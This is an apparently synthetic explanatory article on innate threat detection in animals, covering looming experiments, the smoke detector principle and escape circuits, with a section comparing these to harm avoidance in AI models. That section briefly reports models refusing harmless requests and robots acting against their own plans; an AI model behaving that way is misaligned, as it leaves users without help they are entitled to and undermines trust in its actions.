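# Innate Threat Detection in Animals and What It Suggests for Harm Avoidance in AI

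## Recognising a danger never met before

Innate threat detection is an animal's ability to defend itself against a danger it has never encountered. In *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli* (2013), Yilmaz and Meister placed laboratory mice in a box with a screen for a ceiling and showed them a black disc that grew rapidly overhead. The first time they saw the disc, most of the mice ran to a shelter and the others froze, although they had grown up in animal houses and had never seen a hawk.

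Ordinary learning cannot explain how an animal recognises a danger it has never met. An animal can learn by trial and error only if it survives its errors, and a mouse that waits to find out what a hawk does rarely will. In most laboratory studies of learned fear, the experimenter pairs a harmless sound with an electric shock until the animal fears the sound. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* (Evans, Stempel and colleagues, 2019) points out that relying on pain to learn about threats would be a dangerous strategy in the wild. Natural selection avoids this problem because a lineage can meet a predator many times, even if the first mistake kills an individual. Mice that happened to run from dark, expanding shapes left more descendants than mice that stayed.

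Mice seem to inherit a sensitivity to looming, the accelerating growth of an object's image on the eye as the object approaches. This can alert them to an unfamiliar predator, which matters because they could hardly inherit a picture of every bird that might eat them. Looming is an abstract feature, meaning that many different dangers share it and an animal can detect it without identifying the object. For example, a stooping hawk and a falling branch both loom, though they have little else in common. According to *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response*, the sight of something approaching fast usually signals danger throughout the animal kingdom. But an animal that relies on looming may flee from a harmless pigeon and miss a snake that is lying still.

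An innate response is one that appears in an animal with no experience of the stimulus that triggers it. An animal that has never met a particular threat is naive to that threat. Silva, Gross and Gräff (2016), in *The neural circuits of innate fear*, apply nearly the same test, requiring that the stimulus provoke defence although it has never hurt the animal and the animal has never learned that it is dangerous. Some philosophers would drop the term "innate" altogether. In *Innateness in Mind*, Peter Carruthers reports Paul Griffiths's objection that the word conflates three ideas: that a trait develops reliably in many environments, that every member of the species has it, and that it is an adaptation. Many traits have only one or two of these properties. Carruthers responds by using "innate" to mean only "unlearned".

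In this sense, an innate response can still change with experience. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, kept young mice in darkness for a week before showing them a looming disc. These mice escaped on 22% of presentations, compared with 54% for mice kept under normal lighting, and froze more often. Neither group had seen the disc before the test, so both escaping and freezing were innate, but a week of normal vision changed which response the mice tended to choose.

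### What an animal can inherit

The most direct way for an animal to inherit recognition of a danger is through a built-in detector tied to a response. Evans and colleagues describe cells in the visual system that fire faster when a dark shape expands, and receptors in the rodent nose that detect chemicals given off by other species and send signals to defensive regions of the brain. In the mouse, a short pathway through the midbrain links the eye to the cells that start an escape. A detector of this kind works quickly, even at the first encounter, but it can't detect a danger that lacks the feature it responds to. Experience can strengthen or weaken it, but only selection over many generations can build a new one.

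Selection can also bias what an animal learns. Prepared learning is an inherited tendency to learn some associations faster than others, or to keep them longer. Animals that learn this way still need experience, but less of it, and they can learn from another animal's injury. Cyprinid fish, the family of carp and minnows, respond innately to a substance that escapes from the bodies of injured fish of their own kind. Evans and colleagues describe how a fish that detects this substance together with the signs of an unfamiliar predator learns to treat that predator as dangerous.

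The same fish, having learned to recognise one predator, also avoid similar species they have never met. Psychologists call this spread of a learned fear to stimuli resembling the original one fear generalization. Because any two things resemble each other in some respect, a fish could extend its lesson by smell, body shape or colour, and perhaps only one of these would protect it from the next predator. Recognising an unfamiliar danger therefore depends largely on whatever determines which resemblances count, whether inheritance or earlier learning.

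### Misses and false alarms

Whether its sense of danger is innate or learned, an animal has to act on uncertain evidence. A rustle in the grass may be a lion or the wind. Loud rustles are more likely than soft ones to come from a lion, but lions and wind overlap in loudness, so no threshold separates them cleanly. An animal that flees at faint sounds will seldom miss a lion but will waste much of its day running, while one that waits for loud sounds will eat better but is more likely to be killed. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

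Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, given the cue. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm, such as the energy and feeding time that an animal loses by running from nothing, and C_M the cost of a miss, measured as the extra loss from staying when it should have fled. Fleeing is a mistake only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_F. Staying is a mistake only if there is danger, so its expected cost is *p* × C_M. The animal does better to flee when

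*p* × C_M > (1 − *p*) × C_F,

and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, an animal should flee when danger is more likely than not. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, it should flee whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. When a noise has a 2% chance of meaning danger, the expected harm is 1.98 units if the animal stays and 0.98 if it flees, so it should run even though the noise is almost certainly harmless.

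Randolph Nesse's *The smoke detector principle* (2018) gives this result its usual name. People put up with a smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast because they want one that goes off in every fire, and Nesse argues that natural selection has set the body's defences, from coughing and vomiting to panic, in the same way. In his example, an animal uses 100 calories by fleeing and loses 10,000 if a lion attacks and it doesn't defend itself. He divides the first figure by the second and also gets 1%. The two formulas agree because an animal that flees a real lion still uses 100 calories. The net loss from a miss is therefore 9,900 calories, and 100/(100 + 9,900) is 1%.

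Nesse adds that 99% of such flights will be false alarms. That figure holds for cues exactly at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from a lion, so the overall share of false alarms depends on how common lions are and how distinctive they sound. Nesse's earlier article, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, gives an example that assumes a miss does a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm, one cue in ten comes from a real danger, and the average dangerous cue is two standard deviations stronger than the average harmless one. The best threshold then catches 99.96% of dangers, and 89% of all alarms are false. If the gap between the two kinds of cue doubles, the share of false alarms drops to 65% while misses stay below one in a thousand, so better information helps considerably, but most alarms should still be false even with a very good detector.

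Wild birds make many such errors. More than half of the anti-predator responses of greylag goose flocks occur with no predator nearby, as do more than three quarters of those of semipalmated sandpipers and willow tits, according to The Conversation's *Why prey animals often see threats where there are none*. The principle predicts high rates like these, but a detector that was simply inaccurate would produce them too.

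The derivation treats each alarm as a single, isolated choice, but an animal that faces the choice repeatedly may do better to flee less readily as predators become more common. The standard theory predicts the opposite, because any given rustle is then more likely to be a predator. In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) modelled an animal that must repeatedly choose between feeding and fleeing. It burns one unit of reserves at each step, gains two if it feeds, and dies if it runs out of reserves or feeds while a predator is present. In this model, raising the chance of danger from 5% to 20% made the best strategy bolder. If every later hour is equally dangerous, an animal that flees will have to take the same risk later with less in reserve. When danger is likely to pass soon, waiting is worthwhile and the animal should flee readily. The inequality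 still holds, but C_F and C_M are no longer constants, since both depend on what the animal can expect from the rest of its life.

The inequality also doesn't show where *p* comes from. A naive animal has no experience of its own from which to estimate it. It relies instead on its ancestors' experience, through an inherited response to a feature that accompanied danger often enough, over enough generations, for selection to build that response. The response works for a new predator as long as the predator shares the feature.

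### Defensive behaviour and the feeling of fear

A mouse that runs for shelter has detected a threat, but its behaviour does not show whether it feels afraid. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, argues that humans and other mammals share "defensive survival circuits" that detect threats and start protective reactions. Conscious fear, in his view, is a separate product of cognitive circuits in the cortex. He points out that people who see a threatening image too briefly to notice it can react physically yet report no fear. He would therefore rename fear conditioning, the procedure of pairing a neutral stimulus with something unpleasant, "threat conditioning". *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals* contrasts LeDoux's position with that of Michael Fanselow, who defines fear as the activation of the defensive system itself,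 including feelings.

### The question for artificial intelligence

Developers of language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text, face a version of the mouse's problem. They can train a model on examples of harmful requests, but people will ask for things that no example covered. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* that the longer a model stays in use, the more likely it is to meet morally relevant situations that are new to it. What could make it recognise a harm absent from its training?

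A list of known harms is not enough to recognise a new one. Many safety filters sort text into a fixed set of categories. LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier, has fourteen. *HarmThoughts* (2026) points out that a filter cannot detect a mechanism of harm that its categories leave out, however well it is designed. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, generally prefers cultivated judgment to strict rules, partly because rules fail to anticipate some situations. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the document that models need to generalise from broad principles to judge well in novel cases. This is the company's aim, and whether training achieves it is an empirical question.

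Some evidence suggests that training a model on one kind of harm also makes it safer on others. Del Pinal and colleagues started with a small model that had been trained to be helpful but had no safety training, and it gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of test requests. They trained versions of it on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Every version became much safer, including on a category of harm that the researchers had filtered out of the safety examples. Even the weakest version's rate of harmful answers was about 56 percentage points lower than the original's, although no version was as safe as its counterpart with broad safety training.

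The model is only partly like the naive mouse. Before its safety training, it had learned from a huge body of text that very probably discussed weapons and misinformation at length, so it had probably met the held-out harms before, even though its safety training left them out. The model may also have given fewer harmful answers because it recognised more harms or simply because it refused more readily.

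The two cases also differ in who is protected. The mouse's detector protects the mouse, whereas AI researchers usually use "harm avoidance" to mean protecting other people. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes it as preventing models from producing hazardous outputs and from being used in dangerous activities. A definition broad enough for both animals and machines is acting so as not to cause or suffer harm, but the two halves need different explanations. Selection favours a mouse that saves itself, but it is much less obvious what would favour a detector for harm to strangers. The mouse also bears the consequences of its own misses and false alarms. When a model refuses a harmless request, the user goes without help, and when it assists with a harmful one, the victim may be somebody who has never used it. Its developers therefore have to decide what C_F and C_M should be.

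Recognising harm is also separate from avoiding it. An AI system recognises harm when it internally distinguishes harmful requests, situations or actions from harmless ones, and it can do this correctly but still do the harmful thing. Similarly, prey often notice a predator well before they run from it, and a hungry crayfish flees less often than a fed one from a shape that sweeps past overhead. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) identifies a failure in which a robot produces a plan that shows a sound grasp of the task and of what people want, then acts against that plan. Robots also sometimes do the right thing for the wrong reasons. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a system has recognised a harm.

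## Tests on animals with no experience of the threat

To show that a response is innate, an experimenter has to know what the animal has already experienced. Wild animals make poor subjects because their past experience is unknown. Researchers instead use animals from laboratory colonies, or raise animals without one kind of experience. They then present a stimulus they can repeat exactly, usually a shape on a screen. The first presentation matters most because the animal may learn something from even a harmless shape.

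A mouse that runs from a growing black disc could be reacting to the growth, the darkness, any movement, or any change in its surroundings. To tell these apart, experimenters use control stimuli that keep most properties of the threat and alter one. If they play the sequence backwards, the disc passes through the same sizes but shrinks, as though an object were receding. A disc that darkens without changing size produces a similar loss of light with no moving edge. A white disc can grow just as the black one does, and a small black disc can slide across the screen without seeming to come closer. If an animal flees only from the growing black disc, none of these properties is enough on its own to make it run.

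### Growth, darkness and movement

William Schiff, James Caviness and James Gibson tested how rhesus monkeys react to an apparently approaching object in *Persistent Fear Responses in Rhesus Monkeys to the Optical Stimulus of "Looming"* (1962). They cast a shadow on a screen in front of each monkey and enlarged it rapidly, as if something were about to hit the monkey in the face. The monkeys sprang back, and the younger ones often gave alarm calls. A shrinking shadow tended to make them curious, and a change in the brightness of the whole screen had little effect. The experiment showed that the shadow's rapid expansion alarmed the monkeys, but not that the response was innate, because they had grown up seeing things approach.

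Yilmaz and Meister used similar controls with mice. Ten mice saw a growing white disc, a shrinking white disc, a darkening disc and, finally, a growing black disc. Only the black disc made any of them run for the nest within a second, although a few fled later from the others. Because the black disc came last, any loss of interest during the session would have weakened the response to it. The same disc caused no escapes when it grew on a screen beneath a transparent floor. In a separate group that saw only the black disc overhead, three of ten mice began running in less than a quarter of a second, before the disc had reached full size.

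Every display was unfamiliar to the mice, so these controls make it unlikely that they fled merely from novelty. It is less certain that they had no experience of a similar threat, since a laboratory mouse has probably seen a hand come down into its cage and pick it up. An unplanned comparison also showed that housing affected the response. Yilmaz and Meister moved their laboratory during the study and found that mice kept at Harvard ran from the black disc every time, whereas mice of the same strain kept at Caltech sometimes froze.

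Hébert, Versace and Vallortigara (2019) controlled experience more tightly by using domestic chicks in *Inexperienced preys know when to flee or to freeze in front of a threat*. The chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone, each with an artificial object hanging at eye level to become attached to, and nothing ever moved above them. On the fourth day of life, each chick saw one kind of stimulus on an overhead screen. The researchers measured the discs in degrees of visual angle, which express how wide something looks. The full Moon spans half a degree, and a fist at arm's length about ten.

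When a black disc grew from 1 to 45 degrees in one second, the chicks sped up. When a small disc glided across the screen like a distant hawk, they slowed down, which would make them harder to notice. The shrinking disc caused no clear change in speed while it was on the screen. The darkening disc slowed the chicks sharply, the opposite of their response to the growing disc. Chicks with no experience of overhead movement therefore choose between two defences according to the kind of change they see.

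### Overhead and to the side

An animal's response to a shape also depends on where the shape appears. For a mouse, something moving in the sky may be a hawk, while something moving along the ground could be a cricket to eat. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, Solomon, Janbon and colleagues (2023) showed mice the same growing disc on a screen above the arena and on a screen that replaced one wall. The mice ran to shelter in 42 of 56 overhead trials and 36 of 68 side trials. When the disc was at the side, they took longer to start running (typically 1.8 seconds, against 0.45), ran more slowly, and often froze first, which they seldom did when it was overhead.

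The mice froze or fled in 82% of overhead trials and 78% of side trials. The disc's location therefore had little effect on whether they treated it as a threat, but a large effect on how they responded. Location made a bigger difference with small sliding discs. Mice often froze when one passed overhead, but when one passed near the ground, they approached the screen in 80% of trials, compared with 50% of comparable periods with no stimulus.

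Each mouse in the first comparison saw about twelve growing discs over several days, so these percentages do not describe first encounters. But repetition should have affected overhead and side trials about equally, because the two alternated.

### The sizes and speeds that make mice flee

In *A simple threat-detection strategy in mice*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested which of the many kinds of looming image make a mouse run. Whenever a mouse walked into the middle of the arena, a disc appeared on the ceiling screen and expanded repeatedly for six seconds. In the first experiment, the disc always grew from 0 to 60 degrees, at one of twelve speeds between 14 and 640 degrees per second. Each mouse saw only one speed, up to five times.

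Mice that saw a disc grow at 57 to 320 degrees per second went to the refuge sooner, faster and by a straighter path than mice that saw no disc. They tended to freeze when the disc grew more slowly. At 453 degrees per second and above, they more often reared up on their hind legs, apparently to look. The diameter of Yilmaz and Meister's disc grew at 72 degrees per second, which is within the range that causes flight.

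Yang and colleagues then varied the size. At 80 degrees per second, a disc that grew from 10 to 40 degrees caused the strongest flight. One that grew from 40 to 60 degrees, like a large object already close by, caused no significant flight. The researchers combined the two results into an "alert range" of images between 10 and 40 degrees wide that are growing at 57 to 320 degrees per second.

This range is approximate. The size experiment included only one speed that causes flight, so nobody tested whether 10 to 40 degrees is also the best size at 300 degrees per second. The statistics treated repeated trials from the same mouse as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

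The discs in these experiments grew at a constant rate, whereas the image of a real object grows faster and faster as it approaches. Simple geometry connects the two. Suppose an object of radius *r* heads straight for the eye at speed *v* and will arrive in *t* seconds. Its distance is *vt*, so the angle θ that it fills satisfies

tan(θ/2) = *r*/(*vt*) = *k*/*t*,

where *k* = *r*/*v* is the time the object takes to travel its own radius. Differentiating gives the rate at which the image grows:

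angular speed = 2 sin²(θ/2)/*k*.

The result is in radians per second, and multiplying by 57.3 converts it to degrees per second. Yang and colleagues treated a kite, a medium-sized bird of prey, as a ball of radius 25 cm flying at 10 metres per second, so *k* is 25 milliseconds. When the kite looks 10 degrees wide, its image is growing at only 35 degrees per second, which is too slow for the alert range. It enters the range at about 13 degrees wide, when the speed reaches 57 degrees per second, and leaves at about 31 degrees wide, when the speed passes 320 degrees per second. By the first equation, these moments are 223 and 91 milliseconds before arrival, so the kite spends about 130 milliseconds in the range.

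An owl of the same size flying at 3.75 metres per second has a *k* of 66.7 milliseconds. Its image grows more slowly at any given width, so it enters the range later, at 21 degrees, and stays there for about 175 milliseconds, until it is 40 degrees wide. A fly's image never enters the range, because it is already growing at 435 degrees per second when it is 10 degrees wide.

Yang and colleagues showed mice simulations of these approaches, together with a dragonfly and an apple falling from two metres.

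| Simulated object | Radius | Speed | *k* | Time in alert range | Reached shelter sooner than with no stimulus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 2 mm | 1 m/s | 2 ms | none | No |
| Dragonfly | 5 cm | 10 m/s | 5 ms | about 15 ms | No |
| Falling apple | 5 cm | accelerating | falls as the apple speeds up | about 45 ms | No |
| Kite | 25 cm | 10 m/s | 25 ms | about 130 ms | Yes |
| Owl | 25 cm | 3.75 m/s | 66.7 ms | about 175 ms | Yes |

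Mice ran for shelter from the two objects that spent longest in the range. When the other three appeared, the mice moved faster than usual, so they had probably noticed them, but they did not reach the refuge any sooner. Yang and colleagues propose that responding to this range would protect mice from many kinds of predator, but say they can only speculate about whether wild mice do this.

The geometry also means that a detector tuned to this range would need little information about what is approaching. The whole course of an approach depends only on *k*, so an owl looks exactly like a ball a tenth of its size approaching at a tenth of its speed. Any object with a *k* between about 3 and 235 milliseconds will pass through the alert range.

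Dangers outside those limits go undetected. A cat 10 cm in radius has a *k* above 235 milliseconds if it approaches at less than about 0.43 metres per second, so its image never grows fast enough. Yang and colleagues point out that cats approach slowly before they pounce, and that owls prefer to attack from a low perch nearby, where they already look large when they set off.

The falling apple looms and could injure a mouse, but it did not reliably send the mice to shelter, possibly because running would not help. The apple enters the alert range about 100 milliseconds before it lands, and the fastest mice in Yilmaz and Meister's study needed roughly 250 milliseconds to start running. But a mouse that waited for a kite to enter that range would also start too late. The experiment repeated the approach for six seconds, so a mouse could respond to the second or third approach, whereas a real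 kite strikes once. Wild mice may survive by reacting to earlier signs, such as a small shape crossing the sky.

### Hawks and geese

An approaching object's size and speed do not identify it. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour), believed that some birds inherit a more specific response. In the 1930s they pulled a cardboard silhouette along a line above young birds. The silhouette had a pair of wings, with a short projection on one side and a long one on the other. It looked like a hawk, with a short neck and a long tail, when the short end was in front, and like a goose when the long end was in front. Both stimuli were the same piece of card, so they differed only in the direction of movement.

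Lorenz and Tinbergen reported that the birds were more alarmed by the hawk. They concluded that the birds had an "innate releasing mechanism", an inherited recogniser that triggers a response when it detects a particular pattern, in this case a short neck. As Hébert and colleagues recount, later experiments repeatedly contradicted this result, and Tinbergen came to favour an explanation based on experience.

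The alternative explanation came largely from Wolfgang Schleidt's work with turkeys, published in 1961. Young turkeys were alarmed at first by almost anything that passed overhead. They gradually stopped responding to shapes that appeared often, a process called habituation, but kept responding to rare ones. The rare shape caused more alarm whether it resembled a hawk or a goose. Birds living outdoors see geese and ducks far more often than hawks, so they would come to fear hawks more even without an inherited image of them. Moura-Neto, Schleidt and Shalter revisited the classical experiments in *The hawk/goose story* (2011) and related this habituation to exposure therapy for human phobias.

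Selective habituation is another way an animal can respond to a predator it has never met. The animal can start out wary of everything overhead, learn what is harmless, and remain wary of the rest. It needs only this initial wariness and a memory of what is common, not an inherited description of any predator. The weakness is that it may get used to a hawk that often passes without attacking, just as it would to a goose.

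Mice also habituate quickly. In *Developmental analysis of visually evoked defensive behavior identifies age and sex-specific responses*, Albrecht, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) showed mice of several ages a growing disc five times a day. About 40% to 80% responded to the first disc, depending on age, but by the fourth or fifth only 10% to 40% did in most groups. Among the oldest females, 60% to 80% still responded. Much of the decline lasted until the next day. An inherited response to looming can therefore weaken after a few harmless encounters, which reduces false alarms but also makes a later attack less likely to trigger the response.

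Schleidt's explanation does not account for the experiments with growing and shrinking discs. Hébert's chicks had never seen anything move overhead, so a growing disc was no rarer for them than a shrinking one, yet only the growing disc made them speed up. The evidence for an inherited response to expansion is much stronger than the weak evidence for an inherited response to the hawk shape.

### The smell of meat-eaters

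Prey can smell a predator they cannot see. In *Detection and avoidance of a carnivore odor by prey* (2011), David Ferrero and colleagues measured one odor compound, 2-phenylethylamine, in the urine of 38 mammal species. Many carnivores produced large amounts, some more than 3,000 times as much as the herbivores in the sample.

Laboratory rats and mice avoided the compound when the researchers presented it alone. This shows that the compound can repel rodents, but not that it contributes to the effect of a real predator's complex smell. The researchers therefore used an enzyme to remove it from lion urine, and rats avoided the treated urine less than the untreated urine. The treated urine is a similar control to the disc that darkens without growing, since both keep most of the stimulus but lack one feature.

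Lions threaten few wild rats, and laboratory rats have never encountered one. If laboratory rats avoid lion urine because of a chemical that many carnivores share, that chemical is an abstract feature like looming, but it indicates only that a carnivore has been there, not that something is approaching now.

Avoidance is weaker evidence of a response to danger than flight, because an animal may keep away from a smell it merely finds unpleasant. Silva and colleagues report that laboratory mice seem to freeze more at an overhead disc than at a predator's odour. They suggest this may be an adaptation to birds of prey, which hunt by sight and could lose track of a still mouse.

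### What counts as having no experience

In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman challenged the reasoning behind all such experiments in *A Critique of Konrad Lorenz's Theory of Instinctive Behavior*. According to *Ethology* (1964), a review in the New Zealand journal *Tuatara*, Lorenz's writings had given many readers the impression that all behaviour was either innate or learned. Lehrman argued that when an animal raised in isolation still shows a behaviour, this shows only that the behaviour can develop without the particular experiences the experimenter removed. The animal still experienced its own body and movements, and everything that happened in the womb or the egg. Calling the behaviour "innate" may lead researchers to stop looking for its causes too soon.

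One of his examples was the pecking of newly hatched chicks. The psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had seen the heartbeat of chick embryos push the head up and down before the embryo could move it. Kuo thought these movements helped to form the later peck. If he was right, a chick that pecks accurately at its first grain has already had a kind of practice.

The same objection applies to looming. Before a mouse opens its eyes, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retinas. Xinxin Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow*, found that these waves resemble the patterns that forward movement will later produce. Hébert's chicks had never seen anything expand overhead, but they could walk around, and an object's image grows as a chick walks up to it, so they had probably seen other images expand.

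Lorenz replied in *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (1965) that the important question is where the information in a behaviour comes from. A response that protects an animal from hawks reflects some fact about hawks. Nothing inside an egg could teach a chick that fact, so if the chick responds appropriately without having met a hawk, the information must have come from natural selection. Development may be needed to build the mechanism, as it is to build an eye, without supplying the information about hawks.

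This reply is convincing for the link between expansion and danger, which an animal could not learn from retinal waves or from walking across a cage. It is less convincing for the detection of expansion itself, since retinal waves and walking might both help to tune the visual system to motion. The experiments therefore support the claim that an animal can defend itself without experience of the threat, but not that the response would develop without any experience at all.

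### Changes with age and experience

Mice do not flee from looming discs as soon as they can see. Narushima and colleagues found that 11 of 12 mice never escaped at 16 days old, a few days after their eyes opened. Some froze or made a sudden dash, but they rarely headed for the shelter. Mice escaped from about 18% of discs at 21 days and 66% at 28 days, after which the rate settled at around half. *Development of sensitivity to information for impending collision* (1977) reports that human infants did not avoid a real approaching object at one to two months but blinked at it by four months. A response that appears late is not necessarily learned, because muscles and nerves also need time to mature.

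Narushima and colleagues found stronger evidence that experience matters. Young mice that they kept in darkness for a week escaped less often than other mice. Those that then spent a week in normal light before first seeing the disc still escaped from only 23% of presentations. But mice tested straight after the dark period escaped nearly twice as often when tested again a week later, from about 40% of presentations. The researchers concluded that escape is not entirely innate and that its development requires experience of a visual threat. However, the increase only just reached statistical significance in 24 mice, and "requires" is too strong because dark-reared mice escaped from more than a fifth of discs at their first test.

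Early exposure can also have the opposite effect. Albrecht and colleagues showed discs to normally raised mice at 17 days, an age at which they seldom respond, and tested them again at 30 days. They then responded to about 20% of discs, compared with about 40% for mice of the same age that had never seen one, and hardly ever fled to the shelter. The two studies differ in both rearing and age at first exposure, so it is unclear why exposure encouraged escape in one and suppressed it in the other.

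A mouse's response also depends on how well it knows its surroundings. In Albrecht's study, adult mice given one session to get used to the arena usually froze when they saw the disc. Another group, given three days of such sessions, responded to about 80% of discs, mostly by running to the shelter. Running is useful only if the animal knows where to go, so although the defence may be innate, using it well depends on learning the layout of the place.

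### Changes with light

Lighting can change which stimuli seem threatening. In *Ambient Light Impacts Innate Behaviors of New-World and Old-World Mice*, Reinhard, Vastenavondt and colleagues (2025) tested house mice and two species of North American deer mice at light levels like those of a cloudy day and a moonlit night. All three species ran earlier and faster from a growing black disc in the dimmer light.

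In bright light, the control stimuli (white growing discs and darkening discs) seldom made the animals flee, as earlier studies had found. In dim light, house mice fled from both more often, and the share of oldfield mice (*Peromyscus polionotus*) that fled or darted from a white growing disc rose from 9% to 31%. In their close relative *Peromyscus maniculatus*, the share reacting this way to a darkening disc fell from 36% in bright light to 10% in dim light. A stimulus that serves as a harmless control in one experiment may therefore be a threat in another, and the combination of darkness and growth matters more in some conditions than in others.

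Sensitivity also varies within a species. *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* reports that rats responded more often to a growing disc the more it contrasted with its background. Females reacted to fainter discs than males, young males to fainter discs than old ones, and males tested at night to fainter discs than males tested by day. The rats froze, reared up or moved their heads from side to side, but none fled to a shelter.

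Some of this variation probably comes from the animals' surroundings, as the difference between the Harvard and Caltech mice suggests. The differences between species in Reinhard's study are harder to explain that way. All three species lived in the same animal facility on the same cycle of light and dark, and none had to avoid owls by moonlight. The researchers conclude that the mice inherited both the responses and their adjustments to light.

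## Recordings and interventions in the circuits for escape

Behavioural tests can show which images make a naive animal flee, but not how its brain turns an image into flight. To find that out, researchers record from nerve cells while an animal watches something approach, or change the cells' activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

Recording, activating and silencing cells each support a different conclusion. Cells that fire just before an escape may cause it, or they may only be active at the same time as whatever does. If a calm animal runs when researchers force the cells to fire, that activity is enough to start running, although it may not resemble the activity in a real encounter with a threat. If a threatened animal no longer runs when researchers silence the cells, its escape depended on them. The cells still may not detect threats, because the animal would also stay put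 if silencing them had blinded it or weakened its legs. If silencing has no effect, the cells may still normally contribute to escape, because another pathway may have taken over.

### Approach and self-motion in the fly

When a fly turns, the image of its surroundings sweeps across its eyes. A useful looming detector must not respond to this movement, but must still respond when the edges of a single object spread apart. *Ultra-selective looming detection from radial motion opponency* (2017) describes a type of neuron in the fruit fly, LPLC2, whose shape largely solves this problem.

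LPLC2 neurons receive input from smaller cells that each respond to motion in one direction in one small part of the visual field. These cells send signals to four layers of the fly's brain, one each for upward, downward, leftward and rightward motion. An LPLC2 neuron has four branches that form a cross. Each branch lies in a different layer and points in the direction of the motion that excites it.

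When a disc grows from the centre of the neuron's field of view, its top edge moves up, its bottom edge moves down and its sides move apart, so it excites all four branches at once. When something moves inwards along a branch, that branch receives inhibitory signals, which make the neuron less likely to fire. If the fly turns so that everything appears to move right, the motion is outwards along the right-hand branch but inwards along the left-hand one. Excitation and inhibition then balance, and the neuron does not respond. It also does not respond to shrinking objects or to changes in brightness, two of the control stimuli that seldom made mice flee.

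*Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions recover features* reports that more than 200 LPLC2 neurons connect to the fly's giant fibres, large neurons that trigger its escape jump. It also reports that artificial networks trained on collisions can develop a similar structure. The giant fibres add LPLC2's signals, which reflect an object's size, to signals about speed from another type of neuron, LC4, according to *Responses of a locust visual interneuron*.

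### Speed and size in the locust

In the locust, a single large neuron on each side of the brain, the lobula giant movement detector, combines speed and size. Each impulse it fires produces one impulse in a second neuron, which runs down the nerve cord to the circuits for jumping and flight. Researchers can therefore track the detector's activity by recording from the nerve cord.

*Elementary computation of object approach by wide-field visual neuron* found that a simple product describes the detector's response to an approaching object:

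firing ∝ θ′ × exp(−αθ),

where θ is the angle that the object fills, θ′ is the speed at which that angle grows, and α is a constant for each animal. Early in an approach, the image accelerates and the first factor pushes the firing rate up. As the image gets larger, the second factor shrinks and eventually pulls the firing rate down again, even though the object is still coming.

The firing rate peaks at the same angular size however large or fast the object is. The geometry of an approach explains why. As the earlier equations for looming showed, θ′ = 2 sin²(θ/2)/*k*, where *k* is the object's radius (or half-width, for a square) divided by its speed. Substituting this into the product gives

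firing ∝ (2/*k*) × sin²(θ/2) × exp(−αθ).

The value of *k* changes the height of this curve but not the angle at which it peaks. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

tan(θ/2) = 1/α,

which contains neither the object's size nor its speed. A larger α means a smaller angle.

Gabbiani, Krapp and Laurent (1999), in *Computation of Object Approach by a Wide-Field, Motion-Sensitive Neuron*, tested this by showing locusts dark squares that simulated approaches with *k* between 5 and 50 milliseconds. The neuron's response peaked 15 to 35 milliseconds after the square reached a certain angular width. That width ranged from 15 to 40 degrees across animals but was nearly constant within each animal. Large changes in brightness, contrast and body temperature had little effect on it.

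For one locust, α was 4.7, which puts the critical width at 24 degrees, and the delay was 27 milliseconds. An approaching object reaches that width α*k* milliseconds before it arrives. The firing rate peaks about 208 milliseconds before the collision when *k* is 50, and 20 milliseconds before when *k* is 10. When *k* is 5, as for a small, fast object, the peak comes just after the collision. But the detector starts firing well before its peak, so a locust could respond earlier.

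These recordings do not show whether the peak triggers a jump. Gabbiani and colleagues held the locusts still and cut the nerve cord to record from it, so the animals could not have escaped.

It is also uncertain whether the neuron itself multiplies anything. *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks* proposes that the cells that feed into it together produce the same curve. The two models' predictions differ for an object whose image grows at a constant speed, like the discs in many mouse experiments. Because θ′ is constant, the formula predicts that firing only declines as the image grows, whereas the network model still predicts a peak at the preferred size. Earlier recordings with such objects showed a fast rise, a peak and a slower fall. This looks more like the network model's prediction, but any neuron takes some time to reach its highest firing rate,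 so the rise alone doesn't show which model is correct.

### A threshold in the mouse midbrain

In mice, the eye sends signals directly to the superior colliculus, a layered structure in the midbrain that helps trigger orienting and escape. The upper layers receive these signals and pass them to deeper layers. Some of the deeper cells connect to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that starts defensive actions such as flight and controls their intensity. The part of the colliculus nearest the middle of the brain responds to the upper visual field, where a hawk would appear.

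Tiago Branco's laboratory in London investigated how this pathway produces an escape threshold, the level of threat signal above which an animal flees. The researchers presented mice with expanding discs that differed in contrast against the background. Mice were more likely to escape from higher-contrast discs and ran more vigorously. The results fitted a model in which a mouse flees when the threat signal crosses the threshold and runs harder the further the signal exceeds it.

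The researchers then recorded excitatory cells, which make the cells they connect to more likely to fire, using tiny microscopes mounted on the heads of freely moving mice. In the deep colliculus, activity increased with the strength of the threat and predicted whether the mouse would escape. In the upper part of the periaqueductal grey, activity rose only when the mouse escaped. It did not rise in the same way when a mouse ran at a similar speed while foraging, so the rise was not just a by-product of running.

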